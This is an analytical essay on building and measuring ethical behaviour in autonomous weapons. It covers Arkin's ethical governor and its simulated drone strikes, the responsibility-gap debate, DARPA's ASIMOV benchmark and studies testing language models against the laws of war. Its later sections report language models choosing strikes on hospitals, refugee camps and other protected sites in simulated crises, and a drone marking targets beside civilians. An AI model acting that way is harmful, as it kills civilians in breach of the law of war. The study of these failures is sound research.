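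One of the statements is that the robot has recognised the target. The robot's perception system gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, and someone sets the minimum certainty before the mission. If the minimum is 90%, the robot won't yet fire on a group that the system classes as combatants with 85% certainty, though it may move to get a better look. But if the system wrongly classes a group of farmers as combatants with 95% certainty, they pass this first check.

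### The order of the checks

The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility. It then goes through four checks:

1. The robot must have recognised the target with enough certainty.
2. Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
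3. At least one obligation to fire must be true. If none is, the robot continues its mission.
4. The software must find a weapon and a release position that keep the expected civilian harm within the limit for that target.

The robot attacks only if the proposal passes all four.

The third check is unusual because the governor always has a duty either to hold fire or to shoot, whereas a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy combatant or let him go. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan insist on this in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) because a list of explicit obligations makes clear which attacks a person has authorised. This requirement also leaves no room for mercy towards lawful targets.

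The third check also rules out lethal action in any situation that no obligation covers. Suppose that a robot's obligations cover enemy tanks, convoys and groups of soldiers, and it comes across a lone fighter on a motorcycle. No prohibition forbids attacking him, but no obligation covers him either, so the robot does not fire.

This default helps much less when a prohibition is missing. Suppose the rules oblige the robot to attack enemy convoys, but nobody wrote a prohibition against attacking convoys that carry prisoners of war. The robot would recognise a convoy, find an obligation to attack and no prohibition, and go on to the fourth check. An omission like this can get people killed, whereas a missing obligation makes the robot too cautious. Arkin's definition requires the constraints to cover every situation the robot can discern, but whether anyone could write such a set for a real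 war is a separate and much harder question.

### The fighters in the cemetery

The first scenario is loosely based on the Taliban funeral of July 2006. A simulated drone flies a set route over two kill zones, one of which contains a cemetery. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 guided bombs. For the demonstration, the team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target the drone recognised, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

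The drone finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral in the cemetery, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator produces four statements: the target is recognised, it is a group of soldiers, it is within the kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. The first and last meet the conditions of the prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack and tells the human commander why. It does not check whether the robot has an obligation to fire or calculate how much harm the attack would do.

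The demonstration shows that the software can apply a rule to correct information. The officers who watched the real funeral had the harder problem of working out what the men were doing. The software's rule concerns the place and does not depend on what the men are doing, so it would also protect fighters who were using the cemetery to prepare an ambush.

### The convoy and the taxi

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. There is a regional hospital to the west, a crowded apartment block to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The rules do not prohibit attacking the convoy itself, and they include an obligation to attack enemy convoys. The outcome therefore depends on the fourth check.

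The software begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries one release position after another, discards any that would break a prohibition (by damaging the hospital, for example), and estimates the harm, named "carnage" in the code, from each of the rest. It keeps the position with the least carnage and compares that carnage with the limit for the target. If the carnage exceeds the limit, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it has tried every weapon without success, the robot does not fire.

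The team gave each weapon these values for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Structural damage radius | Combatant casualty radius | Non-combatant casualty radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 0.5 ft | 1 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 10 ft | 20 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 500 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft |

The limit on harm depends on the target's military necessity, a priority from 1 to 5:

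| Military necessity | Greatest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The convoy has a priority of 2. The software finds a release position for a GBU-12 that leaves the hospital and the apartment block undamaged but may kill the people in the taxi. Low collateral damage is permissible at priority 2, so the governor approves the strike.

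The governor would have forbidden the attack at level 1, where the table allows no collateral damage, even though the convoy would be just as dangerous and the people in the taxi just as likely to die. The software would have had to find a safer way to attack or not attack at all.

Whether the people in the taxi may be killed therefore depends on the number, which a person assigns, as Arkin told Weng (2017) in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*. The software estimates the harm and looks up whether the number permits it. People have already done the moral weighing that proportionality requires, partly when someone gave the target a 2 and partly when the team decided what a 2 would allow, and neither decision required them to know about the taxi.

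The right number is not obvious even in the team's own scenario. They call the military necessity of targets in the area "relatively low" when they introduce the mission and "moderate" when they explain the convoy strike. If "moderate" meant 3, the table would allow medium collateral damage, which is also the limit at level 4. Level 5 permits even high collateral damage, the table's highest category. The law makes no such exception for important targets, because harm to civilians can be excessive whoever the target is.

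The choice of weapon also depends on the order in which the software tries them, because it accepts the first one that meets the limit. At level 2, it therefore never checks whether a Hellfire would spare the taxi. With the team's values, and if each missile's chance of success were independent, firing all four would destroy the convoy about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 90% for one bomb. An officer might reasonably choose either. Arkin and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths as well as not intend them. The software applies this principle when it chooses where to release a bomb, but not when it chooses between a bomb and a missile.

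The blast radii also raise a doubt about the casualty estimate. The software counts the hospital and the apartment block as undamaged if they are outside the bomb's structural radius of 500 feet, but it uses a radius of 2,000 feet for non-combatant casualties. A family could therefore be at risk inside an apartment block that the software counts as undamaged. Yet the team mention only the people in the taxi as possible deaths. Perhaps both buildings were more than 2,000 feet from the point of impact, although the team describe the hospital as close to the convoy. Otherwise, the software must have counted people indoors as safe whenever their building was. The team do not discuss this, and it is an inference from invented numbers that implies nothing about the real bomb. In a real system the difference would be serious, because an operator who read that the hospital was safe would probably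 assume that the patients were too.

### What the team took for granted

Arkin's team were open about most of the prototype's limits. They invented the weapon values and the table of acceptable harm. They also assumed that the robot could recognise its targets accurately, which they admitted was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected that machines would eventually recognise targets better than people do.

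Arkin told Weng that he had never intended the system for use in the field. He wanted to show one way of doing the job and hoped others would take up the ideas. He also did not try to code all the laws of war. He had narrow tasks in mind, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, in high-intensity wars between states, and he advised against using such robots in counter-insurgency. The cemetery is therefore an odd test case, because the men buried there were insurgents.

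The simulations show that engineers can write some rules of war as conditions and make a program check them in a fixed order before it fires. They do not test Arkin's claim that robots could obey the law better than soldiers, because that would require comparing their error rates, and the robot's information in these scenarios was correct by design.

### Constraints on behaviour and the "guilt" mechanism

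The governor acts only after the controller has proposed an attack. Arkin also wanted to build ethical constraints into each of the robot's behaviours, so that the controller would not propose unlawful attacks in the first place. This second safeguard remained a design. Arkin's book describes it as "initial thoughts", and his final report to the Army lists implementations of the other three components but not of this one.

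The ethical adapter deals with attacks that have gone wrong. After each attack, the robot uses its own sensors and reports from people on the ground to estimate the damage, then compares the estimate with the governor's prediction. If the estimate exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the software increases a variable called "guilt". Criticism from an operator can also increase it. Arkin and colleagues add in a footnote that the robot does not feel anything.

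They adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted sum of friendly casualties, all non-combatant casualties, non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allowed, and damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allowed, plus an amount for operators' criticism. θ is a threshold set for each robot. The scaling factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for missions of greater military necessity.

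In the team's example, a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb and predicts no civilian harm. Ground forces then report two dead non-combatants, and the robot detects a badly damaged civilian building. The two deaths count for 1 point each, the excess in casualties for 50 and the excess in damage for 25. The mission is of middling importance, so a is 0.75. This gives 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, before any deduction for the threshold.

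As guilt rises, the software switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. Once guilt reaches the maximum, which is 100 in the example, the robot loses its last weapon but can still do reconnaissance. The guilt value cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adapter.

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin says the purpose is to make the same kind of harm less likely to recur. Beyond that, the military version does not learn from its mistakes. Arkin told Weng that his team had largely kept machine learning out of it because they feared a robot in the field would start to generalise about whom it could target. In Arkin's public opinion survey, 49% of respondents thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot and 59% thought sympathy would be, while 75% opposed anger.

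The adapter works more like a circuit breaker than a conscience. When an attack does harm that the software failed to predict, the adapter sensibly limits what the robot can do. But it does not respond to harm that the software predicted and accepted, so if the people in the taxi died as expected, the robot's guilt would not increase unless an operator objected. The scaling factor makes this worse, because high military necessity both raises the amount of harm the robot may accept before an attack and reduces its guilt if the attack does more harm than expected. Some commanders might want the opposite, since those are the missions on which they would be taking the greatest risks with civilians' lives. The team chose the weights arbitrarily, so another designer could reverse the scaling without changing the rest of the mechanism.

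### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor is a series of screens that an operator must go through before a mission. The operator enters their name, military identification number and date of last training, which the software checks against a database. They choose a mission from a list that a superior has approved. The software then presents the obligations to fire one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator must confirm that they understand each one. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

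The advisor also manages overrides during a mission. The governor sets a variable called "permission to fire" to true or false, and an override reverses it. An operator can stop an attack at once, without giving a reason. To make the robot fire after the governor has refused, two people must send separate coded messages, and the operator must check off each rule that the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think this kind of override might be justified if a catastrophe were imminent. But they suggest it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system can err only by not firing.

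The team tested the advisor on only two missions, which one of the experimenters prepared while playing an inexperienced user. One mission was based on the cemetery and the other on the Apache recording from Iraq. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. This does not show that a real operator would read them, and people often accept software licence terms without reading them. The team said they were running further experiments to find out whether people who used the advisor followed the laws of war better than people who did not.

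### Sparrow and the responsibility gap

Arkin and colleagues designed the advisor partly in response to Robert Sparrow, who had argued that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for their crimes. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does this for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners. If a human pilot did the same, it would be a war crime.

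Sparrow's argument has five steps:

1. An army may use a kind of weapon only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers, because they could not predict or control the choices of a truly autonomous machine, and they may have warned the army of the risk.
3. It would be unfair to blame the commanding officer, because the machine chose the target.
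4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine, because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. So armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone answering for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. To explain how an agent can act for itself without being responsible, he compares the robot to a child soldier. The commander does not fully control what the child does, but the child does not understand its own actions well enough to deserve punishment.

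A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine does wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, who was concerned with machines whose operators cannot predict what they will do because the machines learn.

Arkin and colleagues point out that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun, and that most people do not consider them unethical. This does not refute Sparrow, who accepts that existing weapons raise no new problem. Arkin and colleagues also say he overlooks the possibility of programming a robot to obey the law. Such programming might make war crimes rarer, but it would not show who was to blame for the ones that still happened.

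They answer Matthias better by pointing out that the governor's rules are explicit, so people can inspect and correct them. The robot cannot change the rules during a mission, and the operator must approve any changes between missions. Such a robot counts as an autonomous weapon, but unlike the aircraft in Sparrow's example, it has no purposes of its own. Sparrow himself allows that if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to occasional unpredictability, the officer who orders its use may be responsible for its errors, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for stray shells. An officer who knew a robot's rules and error rate and still sent it into a crowded town could fairly be blamed for the result.

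This narrows the gap, mainly because of the fixed rules. The advisor contributes a record of what the operator knew. That record would be useful to a court and to the relatives Sparrow has in mind.

The difficulty returns with target recognition. Suppose the robot mistakes wedding guests for fighters and kills them. The operator has read and accepted every rule, and none of the rules was wrong. The team excluded opaque forms of machine learning from the ethical parts of the design, which do not include the perception system. If that system has learned to recognise fighters from examples, its errors may be as hard to predict as Matthias feared. Sparrow raises a similar problem for a pilot who personally decides to fire but relies on a computer to tell friend from foe. Thorough testing would help, because an officer could then fairly take responsibility for a known rate of error. Blaming the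 officer for a kind of error that never appeared in testing would be much less fair.

Arkin might answer that the operator has agreed to take responsibility. Agreement can make a burden fair. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan may have to repay money they never spent, but they can't fairly complain if they were free to refuse. An operator, however, acts under orders, on a mission that a superior has already approved, and refusing to type a name on the last screen could end a career. Sparrow considers simply assigning responsibility to the commanding officer, and says this would satisfy the duty to the dead but risk a grave injustice to the officer. Typing a name removes that injustice only if the person typing it had a real choice.

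It may also put the blame on the wrong person. If the people in the taxi die, whoever gave the convoy a priority of 2 contributed more to their deaths than the operator who accepted the mission. Arkin and colleagues do say that the people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate them into code, bear great responsibility. They also concede that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of this kind. Later critics of the programme discuss whether so many people can share responsibility without it disappearing.

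Ordinary opinion is less clear-cut than Sparrow's argument. Respondents to Arkin's survey blamed robots less than any other party for lethal errors, but 40% still held an autonomous robot responsible to a significant or very significant extent. Many of them may have meant only that the robot had caused the deaths, and Sparrow would say that causal responsibility is not the kind that matters.

Sparrow's first step is also open to dispute. People tolerate some deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as those caused by an undetected fault in a well-maintained aircraft. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. A robot with fixed rules and well-tested sensors might not be such a weapon. Even if it were, someone who cared mainly about the number of civilians killed could reject the first step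 and choose the robot, provided it killed fewer of them. Sparrow could not accept that choice, because he thinks an army owes it to the people it kills to ensure that someone can answer for each death.

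## Later projects to build and measure ethical behaviour in weapons

Arkin designed his governor to block wrongful attacks. Some later researchers have been more ambitious and tried to give robots broad moral competence. Others have limited themselves to a few clear prohibitions, or to software that helps an officer decide. Since 2024 the US military's research agency has also funded work on measuring how ethically an autonomous weapon behaves.

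### Moral competence and minimal justice

In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research began funding a five-year, $7.5 million project on moral competence in robots. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University led it, with colleagues at Brown University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and elsewhere. They wanted to find out which norms people hold, and then to build robots that could follow norms, notice when two conflict and explain their actions. Taking norms from ordinary people makes sense for a robot that works among them, but is riskier for a weapon because the public may favour an attack that the law forbids.

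In a 2015 demonstration at Scheutz's laboratory, a small robot refused an order to walk off the edge of a table and explained why. It obeyed once the speaker promised to catch it. The governor can also explain a refusal, but this robot could change its answer in conversation. This ability would be both a strength and a weakness in a weapon, because a commander could falsely tell it that a building was empty.

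Another Navy project, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, concerns undersea robots that spend a long time far from the commander who sent them and must still carry out that commander's intent. The researchers are developing a formal vocabulary for describing such missions and testing it on four of increasing sophistication. The values come from the commander and US defence policy.

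Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, who worked on military technology in Australia, proposed a much more limited system than Arkin's governor and called it minimally just AI. Their weapon would recognise only a few things it must never attack, such as a building marked with a red cross or a surrendering soldier, and would break off any attack on them. People would still judge whether an attack was necessary and proportionate.

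Suppose an officer fires a missile at a truck, and the missile's camera detects a red cross on the roof. A minimally just missile would steer away. If the camera missed the cross, the missile would hit the truck, as an ordinary missile would. Because the software can cancel attacks but cannot start them, its failures leave the people in the truck no worse off than they would have been without it. This is not true of Arkin's governor, because an autonomous weapon may start an attack that no person chose.

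The smaller claim also avoids Sparrow's responsibility gap, since an officer picked the target, and nobody has to decide in advance how many bystander deaths a convoy would justify. But officers who trust the software may choose targets less carefully, which could leave civilians worse off, especially those in a hospital that displays no symbol. An enemy could also unlawfully paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks, and the missile would then avoid them. The advantages also depend on a person choosing the target, so the older objections would apply again if an army put the same software on an autonomous weapon.

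An Australian company has developed Athena AI, a tool with a similar purpose. According to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), it identifies people and objects on the battlefield that an operator may not target. Military ethicists and legal researchers helped design it. It addresses situations such as an attack on a vehicle driving through a town, where the likely harm to bystanders and buildings changes from moment to moment. However, a hurried operator might take the absence of a warning as permission to fire.

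### The ethical demonstrator for Europe's Future Combat Air System

The Future Combat Air System is a European plan for a new fighter aircraft that would fly with drones and share data with them over a network. In 2019 Airbus Defence and Space and FKIE, a German research institute, set up a working group on the project's ethical and legal problems, with members from ministries, universities and churches. Wolfgang Koch, FKIE's lead scientist, wants the design to guarantee that a particular person is always responsible for what the system does. He thinks automation can help by giving that person a clearer picture of the battlefield.

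The group's Ethical AI Demonstrator is a simulated decision-support system that uses scenarios the group coordinated with the German armed forces. In one, drones search for enemy air defences. The software marks two vehicles in an aerial image and gives one an 83% probability of being a Pantsir, a Russian air-defence vehicle. It enlarges the picture, draws red squares around the parts it identifies as the cannon and the radar, and shows a green tick beside the rules of engagement. The operator can confirm the target or investigate further.

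Commanders set the rules of engagement, but a designer or operator also has to choose the minimum probability at which the software highlights an object as a target. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer weapons but highlights more civilian vehicles.

Critics doubt that the operator could fairly bear full responsibility for the result. Checking every target takes time, which automation was meant to save. An operator who skips the checks has to trust the software, and instructions to verify its recommendations do not reliably prevent this. The red squares are of limited help because they do not show why the software identifies a shape as a radar.

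An operator could check only the doubtful targets, but would have to rely on the software's own percentages to find them, and a wrong identification can carry a high percentage. The scenario is also an easy one, with only two vehicles in view, so it is a poor guide to how an operator would manage on a busy street, where the software might have to sort dozens of cars before anyone looked at them. The group has shown the interface publicly, but that does not establish how often people using it would make mistakes.

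### DARPA's plan to measure ethical readiness

On 25 January 2024, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, issued a call for proposals titled *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). DARPA wanted a benchmark, a standard test for scoring autonomous weapons, rather than an ethical weapon.

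The benchmark has to measure the ethical difficulty of a situation and the readiness of a weapon. Difficulty rises if, for example, civilians are close to the target, the enemy uses deception or the rules of engagement change. Readiness describes how well the weapon performs at a given difficulty. DARPA's model was the technology readiness level, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. A weapon might reach level 5 for one ethical principle and level 8 for another.

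The principles are the five the Department of Defense has adopted for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Research teams have to break each one down into things a computer can record, such as whether the weapon took account of a no-strike list. The tests must also reflect the laws of war, the rules of engagement and "military operational values", which DARPA defines as the principles that guide military personnel in operations. DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme, though that standard works best when the commander intends to obey the law.

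DARPA's call also requires "test ports", through which testers can read the software's intermediate steps as well as its final decision. Testers need these because a drone that holds its fire after recognising a school looks the same from outside as one that has failed to notice the target. A manufacturer that kept its software secret could not take part fully.

The call sets targets for the benchmark itself, over two phases of a year each:

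| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test situations that the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which the benchmark returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far a team can cut the inputs and still keep 90% of the first phase's coverage | None | To be decided |

In DARPA's example, repeatability is 60% because 30 out of 50 slightly different versions of a situation get the same scores. By this calculation, a benchmark that gave every weapon top marks would be 100% repeatable. DARPA refers to the "correct" level, but someone has to decide which level that is, and in ethics there may be no independent measurement to check the decision against.

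This is partly why DARPA planned an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications. The group would comment on the test situations, how the teams broke down the principles and how the tested software behaved. DARPA calls it independent but also "contractor-led", and the call mentions no power to reject a benchmark. When DARPA (2024) announced the contracts that December, it praised the group's diversity but named no members, so outsiders will find it hard to judge the group's independence.

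DARPA also argued in the call that quantitative standards would be critical to wider acceptance of autonomy. This argument is directly relevant to the objection that machine ethics legitimises automated killing.

### The seven contracts

The contracts went to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

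CoVar's contract is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). CoVar's system, GEARS, represents a situation and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Space Daily reports that CoVar will use these graphs to derive "ethical challenge ratings". In a Business Wire press release, the company's technology chief, Pete Torrione, calls the approach "a new mathematics of ethics". A graph could record that a school stands 100 metres from a target, but a person would still have to decide how much this should raise the rating.

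Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use a language model to help alter a scenario step by step and measure how much each change affects the weapon's behaviour. Saab says this testing also helps autonomous systems learn ethically aligned actions. If the test is used for training as well as measurement, however, the weapon may learn mainly how to pass it.

UNSW works with Arizona State University on a project called Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems. Its leader, Deane-Peter Baker, told UNSW that international discussion of these weapons had remained general and that his team wanted to evaluate whether particular systems were ethically ready for the battlefield.

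DARPA promised in December 2024 that the work would be public and said it intended the tools to be open to everyone. In the call, however, it expected that contractors would need its permission before publishing. Two full phases would take the programme to about the end of 2026. *ASIMOV*, DARPA's public page for the programme, lists no results and gives no news of the second phase. Two research papers from 2025 and 2026 probably come from the programme, though neither names it. Both acknowledge US defence funding and have authors who work for one of the seven contractors.

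### A readiness score for a simulated drone

*REBAR*, by Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), is the more complete of the two. The team, which includes staff from Kitware, divided the five principles into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 things that a simulator can record.

A table gives the difficulty of each recorded task. For detecting vehicles from the air, the table has ratings from 10 to 100 for the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, and the lowest of the four is the difficulty of the test. In one example, the rating is 20 for rain, 30 for fog and at least 50 for the other two conditions, so the difficulty is 20.

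The team's reason is that a success should earn the drone credit only for the easiest condition it faced. This prevents inflated scores but measures difficulty poorly. By the same table, the thickest fog would rate only 10 if there were no rain, and a drone that failed in it would appear to have failed an easy test. Rain and fog also make a target harder to see, which is different from making it harder to judge whether to attack.

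If the drone passes a task, it scores the task's difficulty, adjusted by a few points for how well it did. If it fails, the task drops out of the score and lowers a separate figure called confidence, the share of tasks it has passed. The score for a group of tasks is the lowest score among those it passed. In the team's example, three tasks have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80:

| Run | Tasks passed | Score | Confidence |
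|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | All except the easiest | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

If the drone had passed everything in both runs, its average score would have been 30, but failing the easiest task raised it to 40. The team report confidence alongside the score for this reason, but a buyer who asked only for the readiness level would still prefer the drone that failed.

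Diller and colleagues simulated a small drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marked it. They ran 215 set-ups that varied the direction of approach, the target's concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone was good at classifying equipment, enemies and bystanders, and it usually completed its mission. But its confidence figure for not marking targets near civilians was low, even in easy set-ups. The team concludes that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

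This finding is useful because the drone would have passed a test of recognition alone. It classified the civilians correctly but still marked the targets beside them, because the team's conditions for engaging a target concern how certain the identification is, not who is nearby. A rule like those in Arkin's governor might have fixed the fault, which suggests that measuring ethical behaviour and programming it can work together.

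The scores still depend on human choices. In the vehicle example, the drone passes if it detects the vehicle in half the camera frames that show it. Users can also change the difficulty tables, so two armies could give the same drone different scores. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking down the principles takes a lot of expert work, and that a simulation cannot show whether a physical kill switch would work.

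### Weighing soldiers' safety against proportionality

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) consider simulations that run through too many situations for a person to judge each one. They propose using the simulated results to work out how much weight the software should give to protecting its own side's troops and how much to proportionality.

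They reason that a factor matters more when it differs more between options, so casualties should have less weight if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for choosing among the options, since a factor that is the same for all of them cannot settle the choice. But if every option would kill many civilians, an officer should also consider not attacking at all.

They compared three methods on two invented scenarios. Protecting troops matters more in the first, and the second is ethically more complex. A higher total means the scenario is more favourable for using the weapon.

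| How the method sets the weights | Weight on protecting troops | Weight on proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, first formula | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Simulated data, second formula | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Simulated data compared with an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The ranking reverses when the expert's expectations are included, and Akay and colleagues take this as a sign of how important human judgement is. But the third method gave proportionality a weight of 0.93 because the expert's figures for it were further from the simulated ones than the figures for protecting troops were, not because the expert thought it was important. If the expert's figures for proportionality had matched the simulated ones exactly, it would have had no weight.

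The researchers used 1,200 random values in place of real simulation data, so the paper demonstrates a calculation but does not test a weapon. They also assume that acceptable measures of things like proportionality already exist. They present the method as a way to test weapons, but add that an autonomous system could use it to decide whether to fire. The weights would then affect who lived and died, even though a person might not have chosen them.

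### Testing language models against the laws of war

Armed forces have also begun to explore using language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft plans and suggest courses of action. Academics have started to test whether the models' suggestions are lawful.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three language models. In each crisis, a single model played six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included plainly unlawful actions, such as striking a hospital or a refugee camp. Llama-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, GPT-4o chose 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically reliable. The number of crises with at least one such strike ranged from 5 to 20 out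 of 30, depending on the model.

Each crisis allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama's civilian strikes were less than 2% of the possible total. But the strikes became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on three past attacks, and the average for the models' chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A single-answer test would have missed this increase. All three models are now old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

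Another approach, which Drinkall attributes to Mavi and colleagues, is to give a model unlawful orders and count how often it refuses. Drinkall thinks this is too narrow, because many decisions in war are not clearly lawful or unlawful. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that refusals are a good measure. It tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The proprietary models all refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable.

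Three experts in military law wrote checklists for the scenarios, and three language models used them to judge the answers by majority vote. These results are for four of the nine models:

| Model | Legally compliant decisions | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations across all nine models, and attacks on protected sites another 27%. Models that identified more of the legal constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues think most violations came from failing to notice a constraint. If so, engineers might reduce violations by having the software prompt the model with the relevant rules. But the same judges scored both identification and compliance, and a judge that gives credit for mentioning a rule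 may be more inclined to find the answer lawful.

The three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, so each helped to mark its own answers. The checklists limit the scope for favouritism, and two judges can outvote the third, but the gaps between the leading models are small enough that their order is uncertain.

The gap between large and small models is much too wide to explain in this way. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a laptop, to imitate the equipment that troops might carry, and then compressed them to use less memory. Compression cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31% to 7.5%. The large models ran in remote data centres, which a weapon cannot reach when the enemy jams its communications.

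## Whether judgement in war can be written as rules

Arkin's governor, minimally just AI and DARPA's benchmark all depend on someone turning a duty into conditions that a computer can test. Critics have given four reasons to doubt that this can work, often without distinguishing them. A machine may fail to recognise what is in front of it. A rule may not contain enough information to determine when it applies. Moral judgement may not reduce to rules, even for a machine that has all the facts. Some questions have a right answer that no program can always find. Better cameras would help with the first problem but not the last, which rests on a mathematical proof.

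### Telling a civilian from a combatant

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was an early campaigner for a ban on autonomous weapons. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, he argues that robots lack three things needed to comply with the principle of distinction (Sharkey, 2012). Their sensors can detect that something is human, but not much else. Programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could translate into code. Robots also lack common sense and any awareness of what is happening around them. The Harpy, for example, can check a radar signal against a database to establish that the radar is not friendly, but it cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. The governor does not fill these gaps, because it relies on information from other systems that, as Sharkey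 pointed out, nobody had yet developed.

Better sensors will not give a robot the definition it needs to recognise a civilian. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey imagines giving a robot the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot". The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant, so a programmer would still have to work out what the robot should look for. Weapons are an unreliable sign, since someone may have forced a child to carry an empty rifle. Human Rights Watch (2012), in *Losing Humanity*, adds that a soldier has to understand people's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and concludes that a robot could not do this.

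Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, replies that the law requires less. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) writes that soldiers who want to surrender must show it clearly, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands. Their attackers have no duty to guess at an unexpressed wish to surrender. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise such gestures, as some existing systems already do, and can also match clothing to a uniform. Where fighters wear no uniform, soldiers must by law treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian until that person takes a direct part in the fighting. A robot could do the same by holding fire until somebody aims a weapon at its own side or at civilians.

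This policy would protect the child with the empty rifle, unless the child pointed it at someone, in which case a soldier might well shoot too. It would also spare many lookouts and bomb-layers, since their part in the fighting is hard to detect, as Wood accepts. Commanders who lost soldiers to those bombs would be under pressure to relax the policy. A robot following it could also still kill civilians. In a country where people carry guns for protection, a shopkeeper who fires at looters as a patrol goes by may match the profile of an attacker.

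The wounded are harder to protect. The law forbids attacks on people whom an attacker should recognise as out of action, and what an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear the wounded, but the pilot of a fast aircraft usually cannot, so the infantry must meet a stricter standard. Wood concludes that even a weapon with poor sensors may be lawful in some attacks. But if an army replaced the infantry with such a weapon, wounded men whom the infantry would have spared might die without anyone having broken this rule.

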